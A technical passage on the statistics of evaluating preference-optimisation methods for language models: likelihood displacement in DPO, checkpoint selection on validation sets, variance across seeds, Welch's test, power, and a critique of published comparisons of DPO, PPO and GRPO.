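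The mixed samplers correct an unevenness in DPO's updates. DPO compares preference probabilities, and the sigmoid that converts reward gaps into probabilities flattens as the gap grows. An error of 0.1 in the gap shifts the probability by about 2.5 percentage points near a gap of 0 but only 2.0 near a gap of 1, so pairs with a large gap give a weaker training signal. To compensate, the mixed samplers draw each pair in proportion to $2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}$, where $g$ is its reward gap. A pair with a gap of 1 is therefore drawn 27 per cent more often than a pair with a gap of 0. With the right learning rate, this cancels the linear part of the error and leaves only a squared term. Mix-R computes the gap from the true rewards, which are not available in practice, so Mix-P uses the model's own implicit rewards.

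The proofs assume a short list of possible responses, each with its own adjustable parameter, and rewards between 0 and 1. They also require one particular learning rate and exact gradients, which means every update uses every pair of responses and the exact share of people who prefer each response. With noisy gradients, the guarantee for the mixed samplers is weaker. If the noise is small enough, the typical error falls to at most 14 times the noise level. Shi and colleagues give no guarantee for the uniform sampler with noisy gradients.

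So the 14 updates do not translate into epochs. A real batch holds perhaps 128 of an enormous number of possible pairs, and changing one response's probability changes many others, because they all depend on the same weights. Experiments by Shi and colleagues also show this. They trained language models in rounds of generating, labelling and updating, using a practical version of Mix-P. The table gives the win rate against the reference model on test prompts.

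| | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| DPO on the current model's responses | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

The theory treats the first two methods as uniform samplers, but by round 3 their win rates differ by 5.0 and 4.5 points. The mixed sampler, which is guaranteed to converge quadratically, adds only 2.4 and 0.9 points more. The source of the responses mattered more than the proven rate of convergence. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates, so the win rates may overstate the improvement.

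### Margins that grow while the chosen response fades

Developers usually watch the implicit reward margin during a DPO run, and it can rise steadily while the model becomes less likely to write the responses it is supposed to learn. Here is such a pair, with $\lambda$ at 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability after training | −64 | −58 |
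| Change | −4 | −8 |

The margin, the difference between the two changes, has grown from 0 to 4. The loss uses the product of the margin and $\lambda$, which is now 0.4, and has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. But the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than before. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the cause by changing the number of pairs. After one update on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. After one update on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity between responses. For example, an update that lowers the probability of "up to two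 weeks", the rejected answer to a question about rice, can also lower the probability of "up to two months, if frozen", the chosen answer to a question about soup.

The DPO loss does not determine where the lost probability goes. Kim and colleagues prove that a model can minimise the loss on a fixed dataset while distributing probability in any way over responses outside that dataset. The loss can therefore converge without determining which responses users will see. Displacement does no harm if the probability moves to better answers than the chosen ones.

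Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, describe a case where probability may have shifted to useless outputs. Their models turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of loudspeaker settings, in a strict format. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, DPO models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters produced the right format 81 and 69 per cent of the time respectively, while both GRPO models always did. GRPO penalises malformed outputs whenever the model produces them during training. Offline DPO can learn only from the malformed examples in its fixed dataset, so it misses new kinds that appear as the model changes. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that the preferred settings lost probability during DPO, though they did not measure it. However, the format rate was zero when $\lambda$ was zero, where the standard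 DPO loss is constant and the models learn nothing from it. The models may therefore never have known the format under the short training prompt, in which case DPO failed to teach it rather than destroying it.

### When more training lowers quality

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, reports two DPO runs that differ only in length. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as a customer-service agent in simulated conversations, and a program checked whether it completed the task. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the model's own successes and failures. At eight pairs per update, 100 steps amount to about five passes over the dataset.

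| | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chosen response's log-probability | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Implicit reward margin | 2.83 | 3.93 |
| Implicit reward accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| Mean score on banking tasks | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The margin increased by more than a third and accuracy barely changed, but success on banking tasks fell by the equivalent of going from about seven in 97 to one. Chance may account for part of that drop. A third run, with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty, had the largest margin, 5.05, and the highest accuracy, 94 per cent. However, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 1.16, and performance fell sharply on airline and retail tasks too.

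Across 16 configurations, Tang found the change in the chosen response's log-probability a better guide than margin or accuracy, and recommends choosing checkpoints where that change is still positive. The change takes little compute to track and is useful as a warning sign, but it is doubtful as a rule for choosing checkpoints because the evidence comes from one model without error bars. Lambert also reports that chosen responses often lose probability in DPO runs, presumably including many that produced good models.

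Held-out scores can also mislead if the held-out prompts are too similar to the training prompts. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising after scores on other mathematics benchmarks had stalled. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics always improved mathematics performance but sometimes made the model worse at other tasks. A run can therefore still be converging on one set of prompts after it has started to decline on another.

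### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Since quality can peak at any point in a run, evaluators have to choose a checkpoint, and choosing by the test score inflates that score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent error of 2 points, the highest of the 20 will be, on average, 3.7 points above the true win rate. Checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but not zero. Tang's main result has this weakness, because the released configuration had the highest score of the 16 on the same 375 tasks that Tang uses to report the improvement. The preference pairs also came from those tasks.

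A safer procedure uses a separate validation set:

1. Before training, divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates and variants of one task together. Include every kind of prompt that matters in use.
2. Fix the validation score, the judge and the interval between checkpoints. Set limits on anything that must not get worse, such as the rate of harmful answers or malformed output.
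3. Score every checkpoint on the validation set and discard those that break a limit.
4. Find the highest remaining score, and choose the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of it.
5. Run the test set once, on that checkpoint only.

For example, suppose a run has these win rates on 400 validation prompts, and every checkpoint is within the limits:

| Step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
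|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 55% | 59% | 61% | 62% | 60% |

The standard error at 62 per cent is 2.4 points, so any score of at least 59.6 per cent counts as a tie with the best, and the rule selects the earliest tied checkpoint, step 600. An earlier checkpoint has usually drifted less from the reference model, but choosing it may lose a point of real quality. Using more validation prompts would reduce that loss.

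Methods being compared should have the same number of checkpoints, the same validation prompts and the same rule for selecting a checkpoint. Otherwise a method with 50 checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score than one with five. The last checkpoint's test score is also worth publishing, as long as it isn't used to select a checkpoint. If it is far below the selected checkpoint's score, the method depends on a validation set good enough to find the peak, and generating and judging the validation answers should count toward its training budget.

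## Stability across repeated runs and within a run

Even with a good checkpoint rule, two runs of the same method with different seeds may end several points apart. Researchers call such a method unstable, but they also use the word for three other problems, and a method can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

| Kind of stability | What varies | A measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run stability | The seed | Standard deviation of the final scores |
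| Stability within a run | The training step | Largest fall from an earlier best score |
| Sensitivity to hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate | Spread of scores over a stated grid of settings |
| Consistency of update direction | The training step | Whether each update moves towards the final model |

Authors often describe a method as stable without measuring its stability. *AgentArk* (2026) suggests that PPO's value model can make optimisation more stable and describes GRPO's updates as slightly noisier. *ActiveMem* (2026) instead argues that GRPO is stable because normalising rewards within a group controls their variance. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on a measurement of stability. *AgentArk* supports its comparison with single accuracy figures, in which PPO leads by at most 0.7 points. The standard error at those accuracies is 1.4 points on GSM8K, a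 test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

### Spread across seeds

Suppose $k$ runs of one method, differing only in the seed, have final scores $y_1,\dots,y_k$ with mean $\bar y$. The sample standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, and the worst run is the one with the lowest score. The failure rate is the share of runs that fall below a threshold, which evaluators should fix before they see the results.

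Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured variation between runs in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. They taught a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. After several weeks of comparing training datasets and recipes by single runs, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

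With a threshold of 70, the failure rate is one in three. This may describe the runs better than the standard deviation does, because two scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower. In the low run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others. Its logic score was also about 20 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between runs, but three runs are too few to tell, since one failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

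Other properties of the same three models hardly varied. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The rate of reasoning in Greek was near its maximum and had little room to vary, but length could have varied more. Stability therefore has to be reported separately for each measure, because a method whose win rate barely changes between seeds may still have an erratic rate of harmful answers.

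Small numbers of runs also make the standard deviation itself uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs between these multiples of $s$:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the Greek model, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The range and the worst run also tend to get worse as the number of runs grows. The expected range is 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.7 for twenty, so a method tested with more runs can look less stable. Estimating a failure rate also takes many runs. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of 45 per cent, and it takes 29 runs without a failure to rule out a rate of 10 per cent.

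### Training variance and evaluation noise

Part of the spread between runs comes from scoring. Let $t_i$ be the effect of seed $i$ on the model's true quality and $e_{ij}$ the error in its $j$-th evaluation. If these are independent,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + t_i + e_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_{ij}) = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$$

In the invented experiment described earlier, method A's five runs had win rates of 58, 61, 65, 66 and 70 per cent, with a variance of 21.5. Suppose each model answered its own random sample of 400 prompts. At a win rate of 64 per cent, evaluation noise has a standard error of 2.4 points, or a variance of 5.8. Subtracting this from the total leaves a variance of 15.7 due to training, which is a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

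Repeating the evaluation reduces only the second term. With $k$ seeds and $m$ independent evaluations of each model, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{km}$$

Training one model with method A and scoring it on ten fresh sets of prompts gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Training five models with method A and scoring each once gives a standard error of 2.1 points with half as many evaluations.

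Different repetitions capture different parts of the variation:

| Repetition | Variation it captures |
|---|---|
| Judge the same responses again | The judge's own randomness |
| Generate new responses to the same prompts | Response sampling, plus the judge |
| Draw new prompts | Choice of prompts, plus response sampling and the judge |
| Train again with a new seed and score on the same prompts | Training, plus the evaluation noise that the runs do not share |

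The last row complicates the subtraction. When all the models answer the same prompts, an easy set raises every score and adds little to the spread between them, so subtracting the full 5.8 would understate the training variance. Method B's five runs, which scored from 61 to 63 per cent, have a variance of 0.5, far below the 5.9 that separate samples of 400 prompts would produce on their own. Scores this close would be unlikely unless the models answered the same prompts or each answered several thousand.

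Evaluation noise can be large enough to hide any difference between methods. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues scored nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on a test of 30 questions, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and by up to 13 points on a test of 40. The paper describes variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figures are probably ranges. For several models trained with reinforcement learning, the gain over their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model was within the variation in that model's own scores.

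Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests as small as 30 questions, which cuts response-sampling noise by a factor of about three. Averaging does not reduce variation from the choice of questions or the training seed. Ordinary preference evaluations use hundreds of prompts, so their scores should vary less. The study also found that the same model's score on the 30-question test differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Some of that difference may be leftover sampling noise, but it is a reason to evaluate competing methods on the same hardware and software.

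### Five seeds of PPO and GRPO

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained PPO and GRPO with the same five seed numbers. They report the area under each run's reward–KL curve. Those areas are doubtful as a measure of quality, for the reasons given earlier, but they are a rare published set of matched runs and so are useful for showing the arithmetic. On the TL;DR summarisation task, they were:

| Seed | PPO | GRPO | PPO minus GRPO |
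|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 43 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 45 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 46 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | 2.18 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Both methods have a range of 0.7, and their standard deviations are almost equal. With five runs each, the true ratio of the two standard deviations could be anywhere from 0.35 to 3.4, so the table cannot show which method is steadier.

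To find the standard error of the difference in means, one option is to treat the ten runs as unrelated. The variances of the two means then add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.077}{5}+\frac{0.065}{5}} = 0.169$$

The other option is to subtract GRPO's area from PPO's for each seed and work with the five differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{0.164}{\sqrt 5} = 0.073$$

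Pairing more than halves the standard error because the two columns are strongly correlated ($r = 0.81$). The variance of a difference is $s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r s_A s_B$, so the effect of a seed that is bad for both methods largely cancels out of the difference between them.

Here the whole gain from pairing comes from seed 42. Without that seed, the paired standard error is 0.091 and the unpaired one is 0.082, so pairing would slightly widen the margin. On BeaverTails, pairing also cuts the standard error, from 0.092 to 0.037, but makes no difference once seed 42 is removed.

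Seed 42 is the lowest of the five seeds for both methods on both tasks. If the seeds had no common effect, there would be a 1 in 125 chance of one seed coming last in all four columns. Within a task, PPO and GRPO may have received the prompts in the same order, and an unlucky order could hurt both. Prompt order cannot explain why seed 42 also came last on the other task, which used a different dataset and model. The seed-42 runs may have differed in some other way, such as their length, but the paper does not discuss the pattern.

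### When to pair by seed

Pairing runs by seed makes sense when the seed fixes something that both methods share, such as the prompt order, the data split or the random starting weights of an adapter (a small set of added weights that some methods train in place of the full model). Using the same seed number does not guarantee this, because PPO and GRPO draw random numbers at different points in their code, so the random choices in the two runs may be unrelated after the first few steps.

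Such pairing does not harm the estimate, but it wastes information. Five pairs leave four degrees of freedom, while the same ten runs treated separately leave eight, so the 95 per cent interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.3. Researchers should decide whether to pair before they see the scores, because choosing the smaller standard error afterwards makes results look more certain than they are.

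Matching runs by their results is wrong. If the two columns above were each sorted and the lowest GRPO area subtracted from the lowest PPO area, and so on up the lists, the mean difference would still be 0.48, but the standard error would fall to 0.037. It would fall only because sorting makes any two lists rise together, even lists of random numbers.

### Three seeds that produced one model

A spread of zero across seeds can mean that the seed had no effect on training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on mathematics problems, using Qwen models and preference pairs built from the models' own answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18 per cent with seeds 42, 123 and 456. The other supervised and offline runs also repeated their scores exactly, with one exception.

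Li's repeated runs were identical to the first because the program never passed the training seed to PyTorch's distributed sampler, which decides the order in which a model sees its examples. The sampler has its own seed, which is zero by default, so every run used the same order. The runs also started from the same pretrained weights and sampled no responses, so the order of the data was the main thing a different seed could have changed.

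Li corrected the fault and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models. DPO now scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22, all below the earlier score that three seeds had appeared to confirm. SimPO's score fell from 43.44 to a mean of 38.67. Averaging more copies of the first run would not have revealed these differences.

Researchers can check for the fault with little compute by comparing the first few batches under two seeds, or the losses after a few steps. Scores that agree to the last decimal place are a warning sign, but a spread above zero does not prove that the seed worked. Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and 12 of them had identical final losses across seeds. Li nevertheless reported a standard deviation in accuracy of at least 0.6 points for every variant. The models were scored by always taking the most probable token, so identical models should have had nearly identical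 accuracies. The reported standard deviations are therefore poor evidence of training variance.

At 3 billion parameters, Li reports only two DPO runs after the correction, with scores of 16.45 and 12.43, and gives "σ = 2.01". That figure comes from dividing by the number of runs:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.01^2+2.01^2}{2}} = 2.01, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2.01^2+2.01^2}{2-1}} = 2.84$$

The second version is the sample standard deviation. It divides by $k-1$ to correct for measuring deviations from the runs' own mean, which is always closer to the runs than the true mean is. With two runs, the correction raises the result by 41 per cent.

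By the multiples given earlier, the 95 per cent interval for the spread of 2.84 points runs from 1.3 to 91 points. The interval for the method's mean score is 14.4 plus or minus 25.5, which includes every score from 0 to almost 40 per cent. Li takes the larger spread at 3 billion parameters as a sign that stability may depend on model size, but two runs are too few to show this. One of the two may not be new, because its score of 16.45 is exactly what DPO scored before the correction. Much of the difference between the runs could also come from formatting, because the scoring marked correct answers in the wrong format as errors. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 per cent under this rule but 62.9 per cent under a more flexible one.

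### Collapse within a run

Two runs can end at the same score even if one was much less stable during training. Suppose one run's win rates at successive checkpoints are 55, 58, 60, 61 and 61%, and another's are 55, 60, 62, 48 and 61%. The largest fall from an earlier best is 0 in the first run and 14 points in the second. A developer who stopped the second run at the fourth checkpoint would have had a much worse model. Evaluation noise also produces small falls, so a drop of 3 points on 400 prompts is weak evidence of instability.

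The main score can miss a collapse. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used DPO for an unusual task, training a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. A separate model then answered questions from the reconstruction. Each round of DPO started from the previous round's model and used newly built preference pairs. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for two of their models. Zhao and colleagues count an output as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

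| | Before DPO | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, score | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama, repetitive outputs | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Mistral, score | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, repetitive outputs | 0.3% | 30.1% | 55.5% |

Both runs' scores improved smoothly, but more than half of Mistral's outputs had become repetitive by the fourth round, which the validation rule selected. A repetitive reconstruction can still contain the facts needed to answer the questions, so the model may have improved for this purpose. The same change would be a serious failure in a chat model, so the limits a checkpoint has to meet should include one on repetition.

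### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

A method can give nearly the same result with every seed and still fail when the learning rate changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues searched over DPO settings on BeaverTails, and their results show how two settings interact. The table gives the largest gain in reward, with a batch size of 128.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Learning rate 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
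|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.36 |

A tenfold increase in the learning rate removes more than two thirds of DPO's gain with the weakest penalty but makes almost no difference with the strongest. The combination of penalty and learning rate that gained most on BeaverTails gained only 0.105 on TL;DR, less than half of DPO's best result there.

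Researchers compare methods by the spread of their scores over a grid of settings, but that spread depends heavily on the grid. On BeaverTails, GRPO's gains varied much less than DPO's, but the learning rates tried for GRPO spanned only a factor of 2.5, while those for DPO spanned a factor of ten. Some of the variation may not come from the listed settings. Two GRPO runs with the same listed settings gained 2.10 and 1.91, a difference that covers most of the range for the whole search. The runs may have differed in the seed or in a setting that the paper does not list.

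Researchers commonly compare the best run of a new method with an older method at default settings, so users learn little about what to expect from a limited search over settings. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore compared each method's 75th-percentile model, which was better than three quarters of that method's runs, as well as its best model. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5 per cent with the best settings to 44.3 per cent at the 75th percentile. Many DPO runs barely improved on the supervised model.

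The search may account for some of the difference between SimPO and DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of DPO's $\lambda$, and a percentile depends on how many poor settings the grid contains. A user with a budget of ten runs could get a more direct answer by randomly drawing ten settings for each method from ranges fixed in advance and recording the best validation score. Repeating the whole search would show how much the result depends on chance.

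### Direction of updates

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measure whether each step of training leads towards the model that the run eventually produces. They take the finished model's answers to a set of questions, then return to earlier checkpoints. Let $\mathcal L$ be the training loss at step $t$, and let $\mathcal L_{\text{final}}$ be the average negative log-probability that the checkpoint gives to those finished answers. The measure is the dot product of the two gradients:

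$$G_t = \nabla \mathcal L_{\text{final}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \mathcal L(\theta_t)$$

A small update with learning rate $\eta$ reduces $\mathcal L_{\text{final}}$ by about $\eta G_t$. If a model had only two weights, with a gradient of (2, −1) for $\mathcal L_{\text{final}}$ and a training gradient of (3, 1), $G_t$ would be 6 − 1 = 5, and the update would make the finished answers more likely. With a training gradient of (1, 2), $G_t$ would be zero. With (−1, 1), it would be −3, and the update would make the finished answers less likely.

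Wang and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO's values stayed positive throughout training. PPO's were mostly close to zero but tended slightly negative, which the researchers interpret as exploration. This fits how the methods work, because DPO's preference pairs stay fixed while PPO's responses and advantages keep changing.

Consistently positive values of $G_t$ do not show that a run ended with good answers, because the finished answers used to calculate it come from the run itself. A DPO run that moved straight towards long, evasive answers would have positive values throughout. The measure also follows one run at a time, so it cannot show whether another seed would have led to different answers. Wang and colleagues found that parts of the loss that work against the finished answers can improve performance by limiting overfitting. The size of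 $G_t$ is hard to interpret because it grows with the gradients and spans several orders of magnitude, so its sign is more informative.

### Whether DPO is steadier than online methods

In ordinary DPO, a seed changes only the order of the data, but in PPO and GRPO it also changes the training responses, so one might expect DPO to vary less between runs. Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters allow a small test of this on mathematics. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, is the only online method in the table. Li divided by $k-1$ to calculate SGRPO's standard deviation and by $k$ for the others, so the last column shows them all recalculated with the same divisor.

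| Method | Accuracy with three seeds | Li's figure | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SGRPO | 57.5, 57.9, 58.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Supervised only | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| KTO | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| SimPO | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 1.78 | 2.18 |

SGRPO, the online method, varied slightly less than DPO and much less than KTO and SimPO. With only three runs each, the intervals for the standard deviation are 0.4 to 4.7 points for DPO and 0.3 to 3.6 for SGRPO, so either could be steadier. The larger sweep of DPO variants gives ordinary DPO a standard deviation of 2.27 for the same model size and test, three times the figure in the table. The sweep is unreliable because its seed was ignored, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on which runs are used.

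Other evidence does not clearly rank the methods either. Results from Khatri and colleagues' three repeats of an online recipe, also on mathematics, agreed closely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used five seeds for PPO and GRPO but not for DPO. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* compares GRPO with DPO and a related contrastive method in a grid world and a racing task. In these tests, the contrastive methods could make a model worse when the data lacked valid examples of bad behaviour, and adding an imitation term to GRPO improved robustness in some settings. These results concern failure in particular conditions rather than variation between seeds.

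The starting model may matter as much as the algorithm. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, ran PPO, GRPO and DPO with 20 seeds on a toy task whose true distribution had eight clusters. One reference model covered six clusters, and a compressed copy covered three or four. They report better results and lower variance from aligning the broader model before compressing it, both in the toy task and in small language models.

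Chance in sampling may explain some of the variation between runs of online methods. If the reference model writes a desirable kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples 10,000 responses before the model changes much, about 37 per cent of seeds will never produce an example to reward. Some of the other runs may learn the behaviour. At a rate of one in 1,000, nearly every seed would produce several examples. The same algorithm could therefore vary more between seeds with the first reference model than with the second.

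These studies used too few seeds to settle the question. Even if one method's measured standard deviation were twice the other's, each method would need at least 11 runs for the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the standard deviations to exclude 1.

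## Testing whether one method is better than another

With so few runs, a method's average score is uncertain too. In the invented experiment, method A's five runs averaged a win rate of 64 per cent and method B's averaged 62. A may have scored higher because it is the better method, because its seeds were lucky, or because the two sets of runs differed in some other way. A statistical test can account for luck, but only the design of the experiment can rule out other differences.

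### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The starting model, data, tuning, compute and evaluation all affect the score, so a comparison of methods has to keep them equal, which is difficult. In Li's study of mathematics training, every method used the same Qwen models, code and optimiser, but the training data differed. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's worked solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning scored 54.4 per cent and DPO 49.1, and some of that gap may come from the data.

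SGRPO also used more compute than DPO, about 2.8 GPU-hours versus 0.33 at the same model size. With that much compute, someone could have trained DPO eight times with different settings and kept the best.

Unequal tuning can determine the result of a comparison even when the training method stays the same. *Dr. SoW* (2024) compares ways of labelling preference pairs by training on each set of labels with SimPO. It searches three learning rates and two values of SimPO's main setting for every dataset, because a single choice might have favoured one dataset by chance.

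Giving two methods identical settings is not always fair. DAPO drops prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, then samples new prompts until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues left out the refilling because it was inefficient in their software, which would have given DAPO smaller batches. To compensate, they started DAPO with 1,280 responses per batch. More than 768 responses, the batch size of their own recipe, remained after prompts were dropped.

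Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the sampling temperature could move a model's score on small mathematics tests by up to 15 points. The published results they examined used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and response limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When they re-evaluated the models under the same setup, the gains from reinforcement learning were far smaller than originally reported. A score copied from a competing method's paper is therefore a poor baseline, and researchers should rerun that method themselves.

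### Welch's test and confidence intervals

Once the comparison is fair, the question is how large the difference is relative to its standard error. Welch's test answers it without assuming that both methods vary equally from run to run. With $k$ runs of each method, means $\bar y$ and standard deviations $s$,

$$t = \frac{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}{\sqrt{u_A+u_B}}, \qquad u = \frac{s^2}{k}, \qquad \text{degrees of freedom} = \frac{(u_A+u_B)^2}{\dfrac{u_A^2}{k_A-1}+\dfrac{u_B^2}{k_B-1}}$$

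For A and B the variances are 21.5 and 0.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{4.3+0.1}$, or 2.1 points, and $t$ is 0.95. The degrees of freedom determine how much the test adjusts for the small number of runs. Here there are 4.2, only slightly more than the 4 from A's five runs alone, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from A.

If the two methods were truly equal, a $t$ at least this far from zero would occur 39 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval is more informative. It runs from −3.7 to 7.7 points, so A could be almost eight points better than B or almost four points worse.

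To show that two methods perform equally well, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as one point either way, and obtain a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within it. A non-significant result does not show that the methods are equal.

### Many comparisons and statistical power

Suppose 19 variants of a method are exactly as good as the original. If a researcher tests each at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one variant wrongly appears better is $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each variant needs a p-value below 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent but makes real improvements harder to detect.

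Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. The table gives the smallest difference between two methods that a test can detect with 80 per cent power, in units of the run-to-run standard deviation. It assumes that this standard deviation is the same for both methods.

| Runs per method | One test | 19 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
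| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Five runs are enough to detect only very large effects. If A's true lead over B is two points, detecting it with 80 per cent probability would take about 45 runs of each.

### Seventeen algorithms with equal searches

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each of 17 algorithms a hyperparameter search of the same size. After consulting the methods' inventors, they planned a grid for each algorithm with three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. Within each task, every run started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

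The researchers trained models on TL;DR summarisation with a reward model, on TL;DR with a rule that rewarded overlap with a reference summary and penalised length, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). The experiments took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU processors. The researchers shortlisted runs by reward and overlap, then measured win rates against the starting model on 200 prompts. The table shows ten of the methods.

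| | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| Rejection sampling (RSO) | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
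| KTO | 52% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 32% | 36% | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is a simple predecessor of PPO that makes sampled responses more or less probable according to their reward. The baseline version first subtracts a typical reward from each response's reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE-like methods, GRPO, DPO, IPO and best-of-N cloning consistently perform best. The HH results don't support that for IPO, whose win rates of 48 and 51 per cent are no better than the starting model's. They support it only weakly for best-of-N cloning.

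The order within the leading group is also uncertain. With the larger judge, GRPO leads DPO by 6 points on TL;DR, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points if the two results are independent. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO is 3.7 standard errors, which is just enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 153 possible pairs (18 methods, counting two versions of REINFORCE separately). On HH, DPO's 10-point lead over PPO is not significant after the correction.

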